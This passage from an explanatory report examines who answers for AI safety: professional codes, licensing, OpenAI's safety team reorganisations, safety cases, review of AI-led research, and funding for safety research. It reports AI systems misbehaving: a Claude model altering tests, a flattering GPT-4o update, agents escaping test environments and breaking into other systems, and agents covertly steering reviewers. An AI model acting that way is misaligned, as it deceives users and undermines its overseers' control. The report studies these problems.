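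Seeing the professional code made no statistically significant difference to any of the eleven decisions, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, developers had to decide whether to write software that would evade a test. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems. With groups of 49 and 56, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code changed the professionals' answers by about 27 percentage points, and McNamara and colleagues' correction for making eleven comparisons raised that threshold. In a dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose one of the options, compared with 50% of the others, and even that difference was not statistically significant.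 The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal to behave well. It measured what people said they would do after reading the code once, which may differ from what they do after working under it for years.

McNamara and colleagues cite several studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and others that found no effect. One earlier study of information systems employees found that codes did little to prevent computer abuse and that a tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. If that holds for AI developers, a code will have little effect on someone who has decided that the problem is another team's responsibility.

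Familiarity with a real case may help more than a list of principles. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen scandal would write the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who did not mention it. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not have changed their answers. In an announcement by NC State (2018), where all three researchers worked or had studied, Murphy-Hill still called it admirable to maintain a code, but asked what else the profession could do.

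Codes could be more specific. The preamble to ACM and IEEE-CS's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* warns that without details, aspirations can become "high sounding but empty". A code for people who train models could supplement "avoid harm" with a specific instruction, such as "look for reward hacking before release, and report what you find".

### Whether AI developers should need a licence

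A civil engineer usually needs a licence to approve the plans for a bridge. She has to show competence to get it, and a licensing board can take it away if she is negligent. A programmer who ignores the ACM code risks much less. The ACM can expel her, but she can write software without being a member. Only 51 of the 105 professionals in McNamara and colleagues' experiment had heard of the ACM before taking part, and 39 of those knew that it had a code.

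A licence would give AI developers a reason to take a code seriously, and it could also protect them. At Volkswagen, software engineers told their managers they objected to the emissions software but did not go to the authorities. An engineer whose signature the law requires is in a stronger position, because her employer can't give the job to someone less scrupulous who has no licence to lose. Her professional duty would also be personal, so she could not leave it to a safety team or the customer.

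The main argument against licensing is that examiners would not know what to test. Machine learning still has no agreed standard of due care, whereas civil engineers have established methods for calculating whether a bridge will stand. An exam written in 2020 would have contained little about agents that rewrite their own tests. A licence based on weak standards could do harm by reassuring the public that someone competent had approved a model when nobody knew how to check it.

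Licensing everyone would also be excessive. A doctoral student who proves a theorem about optimisation endangers nobody, and a law that stopped her from publishing would do a lot of harm and prevent very little. Many American engineers who design products inside manufacturing companies have no licence either, and regulators check the products instead.

A narrower rule would avoid several of these problems. Most people who work on a building do not need an engineer's licence, but a licensed engineer has to approve the structural plans. Similarly, a government could require a licensed person to approve the release of the most capable models, without requiring other researchers to have a licence. She would have the same control and knowledge as the person who deploys a model now, and she would also have a career outside the company to protect. The company would have to let her refuse, and she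 would need an agreed standard to justify refusing. Without these, she would become another liability sink, blamed for a decision her employer had already made.

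## Separate safety teams inside AI companies

Some AI companies employ people who work only on safety. These companies assign the work to specific people and pay them for it, so it doesn't depend on volunteers. But a safety team can give other employees a reason to stop thinking about safety, and it may lack the authority or equipment to do what the company has asked of it. OpenAI has set up and reorganised several such teams since 2023.

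### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They admitted in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that they had no way of steering such a system, and gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems.

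They planned to build an AI system that was roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much more of the work. They would first need to train it on tasks whose results people find hard to judge, and search it for bad behaviour. They would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to test whether their methods could detect it.

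OpenAI's Superalignment team was not responsible for ChatGPT's day-to-day behavior. OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing efforts on current models and on risks such as misuse and bias. If a released model had altered its tests, as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, another team would have been responsible for fixing it.

OpenAI still wanted people outside the team to work on alignment. It expected "many teams" to contribute, and invited machine learning experts who had never worked on the problem to apply. Several researchers Gates interviewed had wanted a more specific research question or some incentive before they would consider alignment, and OpenAI was now offering both.

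### The promised computing power

OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted Leike calling this "not a small amount".

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, so readers can't judge how much each of them knew. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been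 "struggling for compute", which supports the general complaint but not the size of the shortfall.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. The source described three possible readings, which imply very different amounts of compute for the roughly ten months that the team existed. Let *C* be all the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

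| Reading of the promise | Due after ten months |
|---|---|
| 20% of *C* in each of the four years | About 17% of *C* |
| 5% of *C* in each year | About 4% of *C* |
| 1% or 2% of *C* in each of the first three years, and the rest in the fourth | Between 0.8% and 1.7% of *C* |

On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little and still claimed to be on schedule. *C* also stays the same as the company buys more chips, so if its yearly supply grew to ten times *C*, 5% of *C* would be only 0.5% of that supply.

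OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence, not to the team itself. It could therefore have counted related work elsewhere in the company, and the team could not point to a definite amount it had been promised. A promise that names a team, an amount and a date would be easier to enforce, provided that someone outside the company can check it. Such checks are still difficult. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), an independent assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was originally going to verify how much compute the company devotes to safety, but that part was dropped midway.

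### Why Leike resigned

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. The company told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Leike explained his resignation in a series of public posts. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities". The forum thread *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* reproduces his list of subjects he said deserved much more effort, including security, monitoring, robustness against attacks, alignment and effects on society. Most of these were outside his team's remit, so he was criticising the whole company and not just asking for a bigger budget.

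The head of a separate safety team ended by appealing to all OpenAI employees to take their work more seriously and change the culture, telling them, "I am counting on you." He evidently did not think that a separate team was enough.

OpenAI said it was integrating the safety team more deeply across its research to help the company meet its safety goals, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said this process had begun "weeks ago", which would mean that the resignations did not cause it.

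Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood this as a shift from theoretical work on more powerful future models towards testing the models under development.

There is a good argument for that shift, because researchers can learn things from a real model that they could only guess at beforehand. But it does not replace the preparation Leike and Sutskever had been doing for systems whose work people could no longer judge, because a test is of little use if nobody can tell whether the system has passed.

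Kahn's sources also described how the team lost influence. Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after the staff rebelled and Altman came back. The sources considered him the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Five said the compute shortage grew worse once he was absent, while another said it had existed from the start. Both accounts suggest that the team relied on the goodwill of executives who also had products to launch.

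Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He attributed the departures to "people sort of individually giving up". His count is a critic's estimate, but it is consistent with Leike's account of a group that lacked the means to do its work.

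### OpenAI's later reorganisations

Less than ten days after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would first spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards. Critics questioned its independence because Altman was one of its four members. He left the committee in September 2024, and OpenAI gave it the authority to delay a release. The Superalignment team never had that authority, but a committee of directors can only act on what the staff tell it.

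OpenAI continued to rearrange the teams below the committee.

| Date | Team | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned about 25 people |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | It ended when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned seven people |
| July 2026 | Safety systems | Its head left, and the safety teams moved under a research executive |
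| July 2026 | Preparedness | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it; OpenAI denies this |

The list makes OpenAI look more hostile to alignment research than it was. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which is a different job from researching how to control a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* nonetheless calls the team the successor to Superalignment.

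During a reorganisation in July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that Saachi Jain would replace Johannes Heidecke, the departing head of safety systems, on an interim basis.

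Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product than one that reports separately. A separate team that first sees a model shortly before launch can't change how its developers trained it, but a team whose manager is also responsible for research progress may find it hard to recommend stopping.

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed safeguards. Following the Financial Times, Constantin (2026) initially reported in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI had shut the team down. A spokesperson then told her, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain.

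The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a team, because both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks. This works well for a danger that fits one of the categories. If a model misbehaves in some other way, it might not clearly be any of the three leaders' responsibility, so Jain would have to notice the gap and assign somebody to it. Constantin warned in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture, though Jain could have it if she has enough time and authority.

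Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists further departures that summer, including the head of ethics and a former leader of several safety teams. The heads of revenue and operations also left as the company prepared to go public. Whoever replaced the safety staff still had to learn what their predecessors knew about the models' faults.

### Staff who work on ethics inside companies

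Researchers have studied people with similar jobs at other technology companies. Most of those people worked on privacy, discrimination and other social harms, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about misalignment. They are still useful because these staff also struggled to get colleagues with other goals to change a product.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners" in Silicon Valley, their term for employees responsible for handling ethical problems across a company. They found that these employees had to work within three common beliefs: that talented engineers can settle ethical questions themselves, that the right tool or procedure will fix most problems, and that ethics must not cost the company too much in the market.

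The belief in talented engineers is a corporate version of Russell's view, described below, that everyone who builds the technology is responsible for its safety. It can lead engineers to take more responsibility, but also to ignore an ethics owner who knows more about the problem. The preference for tools also has a drawback. A checklist lets a small team reach thousands of engineers, but it works best for hazards the team already knows about.

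Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies that acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. Employees often did the work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews. The practitioners wanted responsibility to be shared, with the work built into ordinary product development, clear duties, and rewards for the people who did it.

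*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, by Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), draws on interviews with 25 technology workers who were trying to bring AI ethics into product development. They faced three obstacles: colleagues prioritised product launches, companies rewarded measurable results, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on. Many had to persuade product teams one at a time and took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem.

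The finding about reorganisations fits OpenAI particularly well. A safety researcher who has spent a year learning whom to ask about a training run loses much of that knowledge when the company moves her or her contacts. Each move may have a sensible reason, but repeated moves can leave a company with safety staff who rarely know enough about a project to intervene in time.

None of these studies compared similar companies with and without a separate safety team, so although they help explain why staff on these teams struggle, they can't show that products would have been safer without such teams.

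### Russell's bridge

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thinks the profession made a mistake when it treated safety as a separate subject. Civil engineers consider keeping a bridge standing part of designing it, so a collapse is a failure of bridge design. Similarly, Russell argues, a system that pursues the wrong objective is a failure of AI research, so making systems do what people want should be part of the field's definition. He also points out that physicists who work on nuclear fusion regard containing the reaction as a central part of their job.

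If Russell is right, a capabilities researcher can't excuse herself by saying that safety is someone else's job. By this standard, the reward that trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to alter tests was a failure of capabilities research, whatever a safety team thought of it.

A bridge engineer can calculate the loads and look up the strength of steel, but an AI researcher who accepts full responsibility for her model's behaviour still has no reliable method for making it do what she intends. Finding one may take years of work that improves no current product. A specialist team can do this work while other researchers meet their deadlines.

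Bridge building also had specialists of this kind. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in the wind in 1940, researchers studied the problem in wind tunnels, and these tests later became a normal part of designing long suspension bridges. Designers had always been responsible for making their bridges withstand wind, but they needed other people's research to do it properly.

A separate team can also be independent. The people who train a model want it to succeed and may have spent months on it, so they may explain away a worrying result. In Britain, engineers from a separate organisation check the designs of the largest and most complicated bridges. The original designers have to satisfy someone with no stake in their being right, and they remain just as responsible for the design.

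Two weeks after the resignations, safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that keeping Superalignment apart from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the beginning, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Researchers may then see the safety team as slowing them down and share less with it. Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt the merger, since it seemed to give Altman more direct power.

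A company can accept both Russell's argument about who has the duty and the case for a separate team, which rests on who has the knowledge and independence to help. It can make the training team responsible for a model's behaviour and employ other people to study the problem and check the result. This would go wrong if the training team considered its own duty finished once the checkers approved.

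### Learning from human feedback

Defenders of both positions can cite the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people teach a model by judging its outputs. The method began partly as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to do things that are hard to define in a formula. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour, the robot had learned to do a backflip.

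The method works in much the same way for a language model. The model writes several answers to a question, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

For example, if A scores one point higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly.

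The alignment team that Leike led before Superalignment treated training with human feedback as one of the three main parts of its research, according to AIwire. The method also proved commercially useful. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it for their chatbots.

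Supporters of separate teams can point out that specialists worked on the method for years before companies had chatbots to sell. Russell's supporters can answer that the method changed how AI systems behave only because product teams made it an ordinary part of building them. Some critics add that it helped make chatbots commercially successful and so sped up the race to build more powerful models. If so, safety research and capability research were never very clearly separated.

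The method's later use shows a weakness in relying on product teams alone. It rewards responses that people prefer, and people don't always prefer what is true or good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the update had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other test results and trial users' reactions were good.

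In this case, a product team was using a safety method, and people with relevant expertise had noticed something. But they had no measurement of flattery to weigh against the other figures, and no authority to delay the release without one. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with companies that rewarded only what they could measure.

Product teams also had little reason to work on the method's main limitation. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that training with human feedback depends on people being able to supervise the system, so it would not work for systems much more intelligent than people. Customers rarely complain about that limitation, because they mostly ask for things they can check. The Superalignment team was supposed to overcome it. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised the training of a stronger one, but a source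 told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

### Product engineers and safety cases

In 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, companies also gave safety duties to people outside their safety teams. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, six times as many people as Superalignment had when it closed. The move shows how quickly a company can find staff once its managers consider a problem urgent.

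The two groups had different jobs, however. Security engineers can limit the damage from a misbehaving agent by stopping it from reaching the internet or using a stolen password, but they don't necessarily find out why it tried. Product engineers are well suited to limiting damage because they know how the company's software fits together, but most would need help from alignment researchers to find the cause. The move therefore did not make alignment everyone's job, though it may have reduced the harm a misaligned agent could cause.

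OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose in particular conditions. For a training run, it might explain what the model could do if it misbehaved, how the team has restricted its access to other systems, and why the monitoring would detect an escape in time.

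A safety case reverses the usual burden of proof. Without one, the safety team has to convince managers that a run is dangerous, and work continues while they argue. If a run can't continue without a safety case, the people who want the run have to show that it is safe, so safety becomes part of their own task, much as Russell recommends. A check before release comes too late if an agent can attack another company's computers while it is still in training.

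Other industries have used safety cases for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a safety case for each offshore installation to a regulator. The operator writes the argument because it knows the installation best, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

A safety case can also become an empty formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. AI developers could make a similar mistake by assuming that the next training run is safe because the last ten caused no trouble.

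A training team should not approve its own safety case. The reviewer needs enough expertise to find weaknesses in the argument and enough authority to stop the run. A reviewer from the same company should not report to the person whose schedule depends on her decision. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research divisions makes that independence harder to achieve, since Glaese is responsible for both. The board's committee could hear disputes, or an outside body could do the review.

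### Who answers for research that an AI system leads

AI companies have begun to carry out a version of the plan Leike and Sutskever announced in 2023, and use AI agents for much of their own research. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related faults, call this process "handoff". They divide it into doing the research, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

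AI agents now do most of the work and much of the review. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise them, redirect them and approve the result. The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI research, so the share for alignment research could be higher or lower.

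Pistillo and colleagues warn in their summary that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments. In their more detailed account, however, decision-making is the least advanced part of the process, people still choose the general direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to train or release a model. There are exceptions at lower levels, such as an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little apart from the direction.

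Alignment researchers have good reasons to use agents. If agents speed up the rest of AI research, those who refuse to use them will fall further behind. Agents can also read far more than people can. In September 2026, OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Shutting down the run then took two and a half hours, so the human response was the slowest part.

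Delegating alignment research to AI is awkward because the AI may have the fault it is supposed to study. A misaligned agent could design experiments that miss the problem, or help train a successor with the same flaw. To guard against this, Leike and Sutskever planned to deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods detected them. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed such a check, because they could not distinguish commercial models from models trained to be misaligned. Other methods, such as examining a model's internal workings, might do better.

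Suppose an AI agent leads a study of a new model and wrongly concludes that the model does not cheat on tests. A human researcher approves the study, an executive relies on it to release the model, and customers receive faulty software. The agent caused the error but is no better a candidate for blame than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. The researcher seems the obvious person to blame because she approved the study.

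Whether it is fair to blame a researcher for a mistake in work she approved depends on whether she could have found it. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. Reviewers also have too much to read. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The low share would matter less if the automated filters chose the right 50, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated its summaries or the human review. Blaming only a researcher who has an hour to approve a month of agents' work would make her another liability sink, because she signs off on the work but has little control over it.

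The managers who arranged the work this way are more responsible. They decided which tasks to delegate, how many people would check the results and how much time the checkers would have. As in the reply to Matthias, being unable to predict the particular error does not excuse them, because they knew that almost nobody was reading the agents' work. The executive who releases the model is also responsible if she did not ask how the study was checked.

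Pistillo and colleagues suggest a way to test whether human approval of AI agents' work is meaningful. A company would plant flaws in its agents' work and proposals, then count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests its staff similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. Apollo has already run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has some interest in recommending more of them, but the proposal is sound. If managers knew that their reviewers missed half of the planted flaws, they could not reasonably treat a reviewer's approval as proof that the work was safe.

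## Who pays for safety research and how much of it there is

Company managers can move engineers onto safety work whenever they choose, but most AI researchers work in universities and choose topics they can publish on and get funding for. A careful count found that only about 2% of AI papers concerned safety, and people who think the field neglects safety often cite this figure. The share has since risen, and the count includes many papers that have little to do with unexpected behaviour.

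### Where the 2% figure comes from

In 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* that about 30,000 AI safety articles were released between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported the result and put the share at 5% for American authors.

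A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. The annual number had grown by 312%, but the rest of AI research was growing too, so ETO again put safety's share at about 2%.

The six-year average hides a rise in safety's share of AI research, which must have nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Over that period, which the first count covers, safety research grew by 315%, while AI research as a whole, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, somewhat more than doubled.

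The latest data cover 2019 to 2024. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. The same calculation for ETO's count of all AI articles gives about 1.85 million, so safety articles now make up about 3% of AI articles. Some of the increase may come from changes in method, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to the underlying data.

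Safety makes up 4.5% of AI articles with an American author, 3.2% of those with a British author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author, although ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. The Chinese share roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024. Safety makes up between 7% and 9% of the AI articles from Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Meta, well above the average. The company figures cover only published work, and companies have more reason to publish a safety result than a method that gives them an advantage over competitors.

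### How ETO classified the papers

The field has no agreed definition of AI safety research, so ETO had to write its own. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts research whose main subject is making AI systems do what people intend, in real conditions, without harmful side effects. This includes alignment, bias, explainability (showing why a system produced a given output) and robustness to noisy data. It excludes most work on privacy and public policy, and articles that mention safety only in passing.

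According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and used the definition to mark each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of these using the same definition and agreed with the first reader 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 simple rules, most of which looked for particular words or dates, and used them to train a statistical model to sort the remaining articles.

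When ETO compared the model's selections with the hand-marked articles, 73% of the articles it had selected were safety research, and it had found 80% of all the safety research in the set. These errors partly cancel out in the total count. For every 100 articles the model selects, about 73 are safety research and it misses about 18 others, so the true total is about 91.

The errors could be larger in the literature as a whole. ETO drew part of its hand-marked sample from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety articles are much more common than elsewhere. If the model wrongly selected 1% of all other AI articles, that would add a percentage point to a share of 2% or 3%. ETO describes its numbers as estimates.

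### How the share changes with the definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simplest definition of safety research, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They observe that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition. For example, some people reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause.

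Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a broad definition of AI safety. They searched two databases for articles on AI or machine learning containing words that began with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added articles by following citations from 11 influential papers. They read the resulting 2,783 candidates, kept 383, and sorted those by the type of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data with errors or unusual cases. The smallest, which they called "undesirable behaviour", included work on systems that modify themselves or resist correction, and the few papers about human extinction.

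They conclude that safety research continues a long engineering tradition of making technology reliable, as in aviation and nuclear power. In their view, presenting it as a project to prevent extinction excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public and provokes resistance from anyone who doubts forecasts of extinction.

This result is partly due to the search, which included the term "robust" and so found many papers about robustness. The search was also restricted mainly to peer-reviewed work, which excluded most of what people concerned about extinction write, much of it on web forums. The review shows that a great deal of research fits a broad definition, but not that the broad definition is the right one. Its categories also overlap for this report's subject. A model that alters its tests could belong under "system misspecification", "unsafe exploration"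 (which includes badly specified rewards) or "lack of control enforcement", where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put misalignment.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a narrower definition of safety than ETO did, but did not find a smaller share. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model sorted the papers into four categories based on their titles and abstracts. Fairness had its own category, as did truthfulness and explainability. Safety papers made up 4.2% of the total over the whole period, rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

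The higher figure is mainly due to comparing the safety papers with a narrower set of papers. ETO's total includes every English-language article that uses or studies AI, and about a tenth of those apply it to medicine. Someone who trains a program to read X-rays is unlikely to publish on alignment, and few papers on medical uses of AI reach the three conferences.

The breakdown by topic shows how much of the 4.2% concerns unexpected behaviour.

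| Topic | Papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks and misuse (adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards) | 783 | 1.4% |
| Interpretability, the study of how models work inside | 657 | 1.2% |
| Alignment training, and supervising systems whose work is hard to check | 621 | 1.1% |
| Monitoring, deception by models, and control of models that may be misaligned | 101 | 0.2% |
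| Other | 166 | 0.3% |

A third of the safety papers are mainly about people attacking or abusing a system. The topics closest to research on unexpected behaviour, alignment training and those in the row below it, make up about 1.3% of accepted papers. Including all the interpretability work would raise that to 2.5%. So 2% is a fair estimate for this narrower subject at these conferences, though not for the reason people usually give.

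The count also excludes the preprints, reports and blog posts in which safety researchers publish much of their work, and the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

### The funders

Philanthropists, AI companies and governments all fund safety research outside the companies, often through the same programmes. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research at universities. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a fund with contributions from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and, since 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft.

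| Funder | Programme | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, with Open Philanthropy | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 2023 | $20 million |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with philanthropists | AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million |
| OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | $10 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Call for technical safety proposals | February 2025 | About $40 million |
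| Schmidt Sciences | AI safety science | February 2025 | $10 million |
| AISI and partners | Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, rising to £27 million by February 2026 |

These programmes total roughly $125 million over more than three years. The list leaves out ordinary university salaries, the many grants that Open Philanthropy makes without a public call, and the companies' own safety staff, who probably cost more than everything in the table. Companies rarely publish what they spend on these staff, and their promises of resources are hard to check from outside, as with the compute that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment effort.

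Another approach is to count people. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2025 at 620, including those at companies. If each cost an average of $300,000 a year in salary and equipment, which is only a guess, the total would be nearly $190 million. The headcount covers people at organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out a professor who spends a third of her time on robustness.

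Microsoft said in January 2025 that it expected to spend about $80 billion that financial year on data centres for AI. On these figures, that is more than 400 times the annual cost of the whole specialist field of safety research.

That ratio exaggerates the imbalance in research. Microsoft's money goes to buildings and chips that last for years and mostly serve paying customers, whereas the safety figure is mainly for salaries. Safety researchers also use some of those chips. It would be fairer to compare wages and compute for safety research with those for capability research inside the same company, but no frontier lab publishes both in a form that outsiders can check. The ratio does show that the field is not short of money in general, since a company that spends $80 billion on data centres could match all the grants in the table with less than a day of that spending.

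Government and company funding also put different pressures on researchers. A researcher funded by a company may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about its models. AISI runs the Alignment Project's competition, which puts some distance between the companies and the researchers they help fund.

Philanthropic funding for safety research depends heavily on one donor. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that 120 safety papers at the three conferences included acknowledgments to Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. A single large funder can support unfashionable work for years, as Open Philanthropy did before most governments took an interest, but it can also leave whole topics without support if its staff think them unpromising.

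In 2022, the Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, closed within a year of starting because the exchange went bankrupt. Researchers who had planned their careers around its grants had to look for other funding.

### What earns publication and prestige

Academics need publications to get hired and promoted, and the usual way to publish in machine learning is to show that a new method scores higher than earlier ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that these incentives give too little weight to rare disasters. A system that works 99.9% of the time looks excellent in most papers, but a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%.

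A short calculation shows why this matters for a career. Suppose that a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time, a researcher needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure, because a model that failed 0.1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials. Even then, she can report only that she saw no failures, and her conclusion holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model does not behave differently when people test it. By comparison, a colleague can show a publishable five-point improvement in accuracy with a thousand test questions.

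Finding a failure is easier than proving there are none, and it makes a better paper. This may be why 286 of the conference papers are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to expose its faults.

Checking other people's safety claims earns even less credit. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. He did not examine capability papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse in this respect. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations properly.

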